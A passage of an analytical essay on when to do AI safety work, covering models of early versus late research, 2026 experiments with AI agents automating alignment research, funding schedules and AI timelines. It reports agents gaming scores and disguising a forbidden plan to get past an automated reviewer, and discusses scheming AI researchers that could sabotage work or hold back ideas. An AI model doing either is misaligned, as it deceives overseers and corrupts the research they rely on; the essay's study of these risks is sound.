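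Suppose the problem takes 1,000 researcher-years, and people can do 50 of them before AI systems start doing 10,000 researcher-years of work a year. In the additive model, the AI systems need about 37 days if people do nothing first and about 35 days if people do their 50 researcher-years, so the early work saves less than two days.

Now suppose that people can direct and check only 2% of the AI research well enough to use it. They get 200 useful researcher-years a year, and the project takes five years. If they learn enough from their 50 researcher-years of early work to raise the share to 4%, the project takes two and a half years. The early work now saves two and a half years because it doubles the useful research they get from each later year of AI labour.

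That result depends on the assumption that early work doubles the useful share. One person who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that human understanding would limit AI research for long. He expected developers' inability to use their most powerful models safely to be a bigger obstacle, and recommended work on oversight, such as monitoring a model's reasoning or having models argue opposite sides in front of a judge. This would help with every research problem at once. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can yet scientifically estimate the risk of using a model, and that doing so would take the kind of basic research he was defending. Even if the reply is right, oversight research is also early work that multiplies later AI labour, so the disagreement is over which early work does this best.

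Another person found language models useful only for questions he could almost answer himself, because he usually had to reject several convincing wrong answers before he got a right one. He suggested that the multiplier might even be negative for someone who could not tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

### What AI researchers could do in 2026

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 gave AI agents research to do, with very different results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to requests disguised to get round a model's safeguards. Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one behaviour at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training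 method, spent about half an hour training a small open model on one chip, received the model's scores on three to five tests and tried again. The rules barred agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

On all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8 and raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This trial is closer to the intended use, in which each AI system helps align a stronger successor. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the score covered only the ten failures.

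For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which inflates it. The difference in cost matters more to anyone planning a late research effort. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chip it used for training, while the researchers received $150.

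The experimenters also tested something close to the multiplicative model by starting 30 runs from a human idea and letting the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so expert guidance at the start did not multiply the agents' progress on these problems. But all the agents had read the same human research, and they relied on it heavily. In one trial on reducing sycophancy, leaving out the literature review lowered the share of the possible improvement they achieved from 29% to 21%, and 98% of their methods for that problem built on a technique that people had published in 2023.

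There is less evidence on how results change with the number of agents. When the five agents could no longer read each other's findings, the improvement fell from 23% to 17%, again in a single trial. They seem to gain from sharing results, as people do, but we can't tell from five agents what a thousand would achieve. Their strong preference for one technique suggests that many of the extra agents would try much the same thing.

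In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research questions that had no score to improve. They obtained two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each paper's central question to an agent running Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ too much from the data a model was meant for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running AI models and a separate budget for chips. The original authors then graded the results as they would if reviewing for a conference.

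Both rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven colleagues who gave a forecast had expected errors that the agents could not get past. The agents' judgement was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents gave up promising ideas after small tests, and when automated reviewers criticised the basic design, they added caveats instead of changing it.

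Both agents stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so they did not fail for lack of labour. A thousand more copies with the same habits would probably have produced similar papers. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture suggests that better models might have better judgement, but mathematicians could check that proof, which made it easy to recognise the idea as a good one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures, but newer models may do better. Automated reviewers had already found many of the faults the human graders complained about, which suggests that developers could train agents on such reviews. But both papers were bad, so the results don't show whether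 those reviewers can recognise good research or simply reject everything.

### The same labour speeds up AI development

AI systems that can do safety research can also do the research that makes AI more capable. The inequality from the dispute about economic growth also applies here. Suppose that at today's pace safety needs ten more years of research and dangerous AI is six years away. If AI labour makes both kinds of research ten times faster, the safety research will take one year, but dangerous AI will be about seven months away. To finish in time, safety research has to speed up at least 1.7 times as much as AI development.

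Alignment research may speed up less than capabilities research. AI developers can measure progress by test scores or revenue and can usually recover from a failed attempt, while alignment researchers often have to rely on human judgement. Chen and colleagues also worry about this. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train, but some failures may appear only when a system works alone for days. They expect alignment research on such failures to continue, though perhaps more slowly than capabilities research.

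How AI companies divide the labour matters just as much. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.7 and enough chips for all its research, a company that raised the share of its AI researchers working on safety from 5% to 50% would make its safety research five times faster and slow its other research by about a third. The speed of its safety research relative to its other research would rise nearly eightfold. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, discussed a plan of this kind, in which society directs AI labour to safety during "crunch time", when AI begins to automate AI research. The main doubt is whether companies would do it, since any company that moved its AI researchers to safety would fear losing the race to one that didn't.

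Some people have drawn the opposite conclusion from Hanson's and want this final period to begin soon. They argue that if it starts while chips are scarcer, AI will improve more gradually, leaving more time for the last stage of safety work. *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, a forum post, rejects this argument because it depends on guessing what will limit AI progress years from now. The post also disputes the premise that the final period is the main thing to think about.

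### Work that people cannot check

Human researchers have to decide whether to rely on what the AI systems produce. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that could happen even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. The research looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, so developers believe they have aligned the next system when they haven't. This is worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can still stop.

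Adding more AI reviewers does not necessarily help. If each of five reviewers independently misses a serious error 30% of the time, all five miss it in about one case in 400. If they are copies that all miss the same errors, the chance stays at 30%.

Carlsmith thinks the danger varies with the kind of research. People can judge some work by whether a number improves, such as the test scores in Chen's experiment. Ordinary science is harder to judge, but people have a good record of checking experiments and mathematics. They can check what he calls conceptual research only by thinking about whether it is right. This includes philosophy, forecasts of the distant future, and part of alignment research. He would automate the experimental part of alignment research first, then have those AI researchers do a huge amount of work on methods for checking the rest.

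Carlsmith's categories differ from the division between serial and parallel work. He does not count general relativity, one of Soares's examples of serial work, as conceptual research, because astronomers could test its predictions. A fast AI researcher might therefore work through a long chain of theory, and people could check the result by experiment without following every step. The philosophical problems Dai raises would be much harder to hand over, even to a very fast system, because he doubts that people could recognise a correct answer.

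### How long AI researchers would be both useful and trustworthy

Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems can help a great deal with safety but cannot yet cause a catastrophe, given the controls on them. The whole chain of research has to fit into that period. If it lasts six months, AI researchers would have to work fifty times as fast as people to finish a 25-year chain, and no step could wait for slow experiments or human approval.

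The period could be shorter still, or never arrive, if capable systems start scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while seeking power. A scheming AI researcher could sabotage its work or hold back good ideas, so people would need much stronger evidence before relying on anything it produced. In April 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. He also hoped that if AI systems could do this research soon, they would resemble those models. If they did scheme, he would still consider using them for work that people can check thoroughly, but he calls this very dangerous and would look for another plan first.

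Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most cases were mild, such as resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but a few agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past an automated reviewer. None of the cheating affected the methods the study reported. They add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so we can infer little from the low rate about a system that does try hard.

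Carlsmith also lists more mundane obstacles. Alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to learn from and few experts to give feedback. Companies may not provide enough staff or chips when the time comes, and people may become complacent beforehand because they expect AI to help. He also thinks an early attempt to use AI labour could waste time if slightly better models would have done the same work far more efficiently. He considers it extremely dangerous to rush the work during an intelligence explosion, even with good AI researchers, so he still wants companies to be able to slow AI development.

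### Which problems can wait for AI

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon transform drug discovery, searching for new drugs by hand today has limited value because AI systems will quickly overtake it. They also see little reason to prepare much for nanotechnology, which they expect late in the explosion, though they would like at least a few people to become experts in it.

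Alignment is a special case because people and weaker AI systems have to solve it before there is an aligned superintelligence to help. Other problems may also arise before AI can help with them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to take over a country, and a later superintelligence under the group's control would not give the power back.

Some solutions are available only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could agree now to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever country develops it first. While neither knows who will win, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Once one country has won, it would no longer have this reason to sign.

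Built-in delays are another reason to begin early. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty even if AI drafts it in minutes, and officials who will have to make decisions during an intelligence explosion need time to learn about the subject. In 2025, security and purchasing rules made it hard for many British and American civil servants who worked on sensitive matters to use the best AI models.

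MacAskill and Moorhouse also recommend work that would let AI systems help sooner, such as collecting specialised data and turning vague problems into well-defined questions. If AI researchers can do 10,000 researcher-years of work a year, a test that lets them start on a problem one month earlier is worth more than 800 researcher-years, even if it takes a few people several years to design.

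## How to divide work between now and later

A good test for future AI researchers is worth preparing early, while searching for new drugs by hand can wait. Ord drew a similar distinction in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in Oxford. He thought nearsightedness was a reason to leave most research on specific risks until later, but he also described work that loses value each year it is delayed.

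### Work that pays off over many years

Course setting means checking whether people are working on the right thing and changing direction if they are not. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it should be training people who could work on several. If fifty people a year start the wrong training, correcting the mistake after two years rather than ten keeps four hundred people from starting it.

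Self-improvement covers education, better organisation and anything else that makes later work more productive without much upkeep. People who study early in their careers can use what they learn for longer. But a deadline limits how much study makes sense. Suppose two years of training make a researcher 50% more productive. If the deadline is six years away, she gets the same amount done with or without the training, because four years at one and a half times her old speed equal six years at the old speed. She should take the training only if she expects to have more than six years.

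Growth means using work now to have more people or money later. Ord thought that an hour spent on building a movement early could well produce a hundred extra hours of work later. A return that large requires good recruiters and a long wait. If each recruit brings in others and the movement grows by 20% a year, one extra person becomes about six people after ten years and about 95 after 25. Growth slows once the movement has reached most of the people who might join. Ord warned that if a movement grows too fast, newcomers can change its values or it can fall apart.

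He thought growth or course setting could plausibly produce ten times as much value. If he measured this against the same baseline as his guess of less than a tenth for early research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth about a hundred hours of technical research. He therefore recommended a decade with more of this preparatory work, followed by decades with more research on specific risks.

That decade ended in 2024, and AI is now much closer by Ord's estimate. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) gives 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. By his reasoning, a larger share of the work should now be research.

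### A field needs something to study

One reader of Ord's essay argued that recruiters also need interesting research to attract people who want to do research, because talking about it attracts people who like to talk. The reader added that a movement may disband, or its members may lose interest, before the date set for the real work.

Ord had partly allowed for this. He accepted that early research could give the subject enough academic standing to attract mainstream scientists, and that a movement would struggle to survive if everything stayed abstract for long. But he valued such research mainly for the people, money and guidance it would bring. The reader thought the results mattered too, because somebody has to do the work eventually.

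A group that wants to attract others should pick problems on which newcomers can make progress, even if the solutions are out of date by the time anyone needs them. If it wants to use the results, it should look for problems that much later systems will still have.

Hanson objected to both reasons for starting early. AI Impacts had suggested to him that today's problems would probably share some parts with those of later systems, so a field built now would gain useful knowledge. He replied that founding a field to study nuclear war in the year 1000 would have been silly. He added that two countries may both be better off if a treaty keeps them from building a certain weapon, but someone who foresaw this a thousand years ago could have done little except say that such a treaty might one day be useful.

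Under Hanson's rule, people should build a field only just before they need it, so when they should start depends on how long the field takes to build. Ord's example is AI governance. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field, and Ord did not know what Dafoe was talking about. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. If ten years is typical and AI arrives at Ord's median date, people who follow Hanson's rule should start by 2028.

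Hanson wants a few people to keep watch, and they have to work on the problem a little because they can't judge whether the time has come without knowing the subject. He thought a dozen could be enough, or perhaps a hundred if their work also advanced other subjects, such as decision theory, the study of rational choice. He worried that the public would stop listening to warnings, mainly because of the much larger number of enthusiasts. He said computer-security experts can give measured warnings because they don't have 100,000 fans shouting along with them.

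A dozen people may be enough to notice a warning sign, but they would take longer than a hundred to train everyone else. Suppose each experienced researcher can train two newcomers a year, who can then train others. Twelve researchers would become about a thousand after four years, while a hundred would become 900 after two. Keeping the larger group shortens recruitment by about two years, which could determine whether there is enough time after the warning.

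### When nobody knows the deadline

Ord and Hanson both based their advice on a rough idea of when AI would arrive. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that being very unsure of the date is a reason to do more research now, aimed at the possibility that the deadline is close. Only people working today can help with a problem that is ten years away, while many more people will have a chance to work on one that turns out to be fifty years away.

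His argument depends on how much difference extra work makes. Suppose that nobody knows whether a problem takes 1 researcher-year or 10,000, and that each order of magnitude is equally likely. There is then a 25% chance that it takes between 1 and 10 researcher-years, a 25% chance that it takes between 10 and 100, and so on. If people do x researcher-years of work by the deadline, the chance that this is enough is

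log₁₀(x) / 4.

Every tenfold increase in work adds 25 percentage points, so each extra researcher-year adds less than the one before. When the total is x researcher-years, one more adds about 1/(9.2x), so its value is inversely proportional to the total.

| Researcher-years that others will do by the deadline | Chance of success without extra work | Gain from 100 more researcher-years |
|---|---|---|
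| 10 | 25% | 26 points |
| 100 | 50% | 7.5 points |
| 1,000 | 75% | 1 point |
| 5,000 | 92% | 0.2 points |

Returns diminish in this example because, once the total effort is large, the problem is either already solved or so hard that another hundred researcher-years will probably not be enough. Crowding is not the cause, since every researcher-year counts in full, exactly as in Hanson's premise that only total effort matters.

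Suppose there is a 10% chance of an early deadline, by which others will have done 10 researcher-years of work, and a 90% chance of a late one, by which they will have done 1,000. Another 100 researcher-years would raise the overall chance of success by 2.6 percentage points if aimed at the early deadline, and by 0.9 points if aimed at the late one. Preparing for the early deadline is therefore almost three times as valuable, even though it is only one-ninth as likely.

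This conclusion would change if people knew how hard the problem was. If it was certain to take about 1,000 researcher-years, raising the total from 10 to 110 by the early deadline would not help, while adding 100 by the late deadline could decide whether it was solved. Extra work before an early deadline would also be useless if the problem required a long series of steps that had to be done one after another.

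### Two estimates for AI

Cotton-Barratt applied the argument to AI by comparing the case where human-level AI arrives within twenty years of 2015 with the case where it arrives in the fifty years after that. He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to guess the ratios he needed.

| Ratio | Median guess | Range of guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes early, compared with late | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
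| Relevance of today's work if AI comes early, compared with late | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Total work on the problem if AI comes late, compared with early | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Work already done on the late case, compared with the early case | 3 | 1 to 10 |

His first model assumes that extra work today does not change how much work others do later. The value of preparing for early AI, relative to late AI, is then the product of the first three ratios:

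0.22 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 3.3.

The second ratio is above 1 because of nearsightedness. The third ratio favours early AI because extra work is worth more when added to a smaller total.

His second model makes the opposite assumption, that work breeds more work. Suppose people have done h researcher-years so far, and this total will have grown by a factor G when the deadline comes. If somebody adds a researcher-years today, the final total rises from h · G to (h + a) · G. With the same logarithmic returns as before, the gain is

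log₁₀((h + a)/h) / 4.

G has dropped out, so the date of the deadline makes no difference. Making a field 10% larger today adds about one point whether AI arrives in ten years or fifty. Early AI keeps only the advantage that people have done less work on it so far, and the relative value becomes

0.22 × 3 ≈ 0.66.

In this model, work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable. One participant in the discussion of Ord's essay had described the same condition, saying that early work moves a field forward more if later work grows out of it, but not if the amount of later work depends on the date or on general progress in AI. This participant doubted that AI safety research grew out of earlier work in this way, and suggested cultured meat as a better example.

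Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models and was reluctant to take either result at face value. Eight people had guessed the first ratio after a discussion, and five had guessed each of the others without one. In the first model, combining the lowest guesses gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. He concluded that neither kind of work is several orders of magnitude better than the other. An unusually good opportunity to prepare for either early or late AI can therefore be better than an ordinary opportunity to prepare for the other. He also thought, with less confidence, that early AI deserved more attention than it was getting.

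His early period ends in 2035, and the guesses are now out of date. Someone who thinks AI is as likely to arrive before 2035 as in the following fifty years would replace 0.22 with 1. The two models would then give 15 and 3, both in favour of early AI. But many more people have worked on early AI since 2015, so the ratios for total and past work must also have changed. If they had fallen to 2 and 0.5, the models would give 3 and 0.5, and their results would conflict much as they did in 2015.

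### How fast to spend

The same uncertainty affects donors, who can spend money now or invest it. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on safety research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. In the model, research loses 3% of its value each year as it goes out of date, while influence loses half its value in less than three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

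Research and influence together determine how well prepared the funder is when AGI arrives. The chance of success rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. Users enter their own estimate of when AGI will arrive, and a program searches for the spending schedule that gives the best overall chance of success.

The table shows roughly what share of the money the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. If AGI arrived at once, the chance of success would be 25% on the easy setting, 10% on the medium setting and 4% on the hard one. The last row has ranges because the text gives slightly different figures in different places.

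| Difficulty | Even chance of AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3% a year and concluded that funders were probably saving too much. The gain from following the best schedule varies widely. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, it raises the chance of success by about 39% on the medium setting with AGI expected by 2030, for example from 20% to 28%. On the hard setting with AGI expected by 2050, it raises the chance by less than 2%.

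The S-shaped curve explains why a hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far off. A little preparation achieves little on the flat beginning of the curve. A funder with decades available does better to save until there is enough money to reach the steep part, but one with only a few years has to try immediately.

#### What the result depends on

The model assumes strong crowding: doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research, which corresponds to a crowding exponent of 0.3. When Cook and Corlouer weakened crowding by raising the exponent to 0.45, the funder spent faster, even though weaker crowding also makes a late push less wasteful. This is probably because weaker crowding reduces the benefit of spreading spending evenly, so the funder can concentrate it in the best years. In this model those are often the early years,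 because AGI could arrive at any time and most research stays useful.

The funder also spends faster when the risk of some other catastrophe is higher, and more slowly when the fund grows more slowly. The funder spends faster if research gets cheaper as more of it accumulates, which one would expect if research becomes easier to divide. The funder also spends faster if research gets more expensive because the same few problems hold everyone up. Cook and Corlouer had no explanation for this last result and left it for later work.

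The model has about forty inputs. Cook chose their values and wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". In November 2022 he repeated the calculation with a range of values for nearly all the inputs and looked for a simple rule that would do well across the whole range. The best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year, and the best rule with one change was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are still above what funders were spending, but far below 35%.

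The model's starting sum of $4 billion was soon out of date. It was a share of an estimated $32.3 billion that donors had available for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. More than half of that $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed less than three weeks after the model appeared. According to the model, a funder with less money should spend a smaller share of it each year. But the collapse also shows that money donors plan to spend later may no longer exist by then.

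#### What other funders do

Trammell, who had made the case for patient philanthropy, found a technical mistake in the part of the model that deals with spending after an alarm. The model gives research spending after an alarm an exponent of 0.05 instead of 0.3, to represent how little money can achieve at short notice. With different exponents, the comparison between ordinary spending and spending after an alarm depends on the unit of money. For $100 million, ordinary spending produces about three times as much research as spending after an alarm if the unit is a million dollars, a hundred times as much if it is one dollar, and about half as much if it is a billion dollars.

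Cook answered that the main results assume no spending after an alarm, so the mistake does not affect them. He also granted that spending based on these results would be too fast if there were many good opportunities after an alarm. In a later calculation, he allowed for spending after an alarm and gave it the same exponent as earlier spending, which seems to avoid the mistake. That calculation also produced the lower recommended rates.

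Trammell's broader criticism was that funders respond to one another. Suppose the best total for the field is $400 million a year and the large funders already spend $500 million. A small donor should then save, even if the field has plenty of money left. If the large funders spend only $300 million, the donor's gift may help, unless they cut their own spending in response. Trammell treats the choice as a game between donors, which partly explains why he reached a different conclusion. He allowed that treating AI safety as if it had a single funder might be a close enough approximation. Cook thought it was, because the main funders share a goal.

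An earlier model has the same limitation. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* assumes that all donors to AI safety choose a spending rate together, once every ten years. An individual donor can learn little from either model without information about what the others will do.

Cook and Corlouer thought the largest weakness of their analysis was that it left out research other people pay for. The omission hardly matters if outsiders do very little, but if they do a great deal, the funder's own schedule makes little difference. The second case had become more likely by 2026, because AI companies were doing much more safety work of their own.

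### Whether early deadlines deserve extra work

People who want to concentrate on preparing for AI that arrives early often argue, as Cotton-Barratt did, that few others will have had time to prepare for it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, argues that this reason is not decisive. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They set aside how likely each date is and ask how much a person could achieve if that date were correct, which they call leverage.

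Cotton-Barratt's models measure how much extra work reduces the chance of disaster. Taylor and MacAskill also consider how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. They think AI would probably improve very fast after a 2027 start, which would make it easier for a small group to seize power. By 2045, they think China would be more likely to lead, and they fear that authoritarian governments would then control more of the future. Both therefore rate the date between these two highest.

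| Date of full automation | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates differ by a factor of three to five, mainly because MacAskill is much less confident that people with good enough values will be in charge. But only the ratios between dates matter for this choice, and the two sets of ratios are closer. Avoiding a takeover in 2035 is worth 29% more than avoiding one in 2027 by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. A person should therefore prepare for 2027 if she could reduce the risk of takeover then by about one and a half times as much as in 2035. Cotton-Barratt's colleagues had guessed that late AI would receive ten times as much work as early AI. The difference in value between dates is small compared with that, so it changes the answer only when the other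 considerations nearly cancel out.

Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers who can start immediately probably achieve this larger reduction, so they should concentrate on early AI. But they advise donors to focus more on 2035, because if AI research is automated in 2027, there will be too little time to find projects that can use tens of billions of dollars well. By 2035, new organisations could have grown, and there might be a longer period in which money could buy research from AIs that people can control.

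They would look even further ahead for work on what happens after people have avoided an AI takeover, such as preventing coups. That work is wasted if AI takes over anyway, which they expect to be less likely if AI arrives later. They are unsure whether people could achieve more on such problems with extra time. The safety community would know more and have more money, but probably less influence over the projects that build the most advanced AI.

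Work aimed at one date can also be useful at another. Forethought notes that research for 2027 trains people who can move to other problems if AI comes later. One commenter thought such work stays useful in that case, while work aimed at distant dates tends to be less useful if AI comes soon. This favours preparing for early AI when the two choices look equally good. Some preparations for 2045, such as building a community of safety researchers in China, take many years, so this doesn't justify postponing everything else.

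### Planning for a wide range of dates

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose between early and late AI. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives an 80% chance that it will arrive between 3 and 100 years from now. Experts with much earlier median dates also allow for a wide range. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks 2028 is the single most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all mental work, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will do so by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance that it will take more than 25 years.

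A plan for the most likely period can therefore easily be wrong. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms, which gives a 28% chance of such AI during the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the next term would probably be planning for the wrong one. Waiting for experts to agree won't solve this, because Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the change is under way.

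Ord recommends that governments, universities and civil society hedge against early AI by preparing for it somewhat more than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly and may even be betting on an early date. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected the opposite, that people avoided preparing for early AI because twenty years of such work would look like a waste if AI did not come. Ord now worries that people who name an early date will lose credibility if it passes without incident.

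If AI comes later, the world will also be different by then. Nine years before Ord wrote, there were no large language models. By 2035, other companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and AI may have put enough people out of work to change what voters will accept. Work that depends on today's companies and politicians could then be useless. Ord suggests being more open to ideas that are impractical now and spending less time on daily AI news.

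He also defends projects that take years to pay off. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and after 17 years it had more than 10,000 members. He no longer thinks it is too late to write another book about the risks of AI. A book takes about five years to have much effect, but he puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at only about one in five. The risk that a book started now would come too late therefore lowers its expected value by only about a fifth.

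In an interview with Wiblin in August 2026, Ord kept his median of 2038, though he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months. He again wanted governments to prepare for early AI while starting on treaties, institutions and technical approaches that may take many years. He thought people could divide this work, with a researcher who can help immediately concentrating on early AI while someone else founds a field, provided that enough people do each.

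The same calculation applies to a project that takes ten years, such as building a new field, but the forecast matters more. Under Ord's forecast, a project started in late 2026 has slightly more than an even chance of finishing in time, so it has to be worth about twice as much as a quick project. Under Kokotajlo's, the chance is about one in four, so it has to be worth about four times as much. Founding a field that grows to hundreds of people in ten years could meet either threshold, even if most of them would have taken up the subject anyway.
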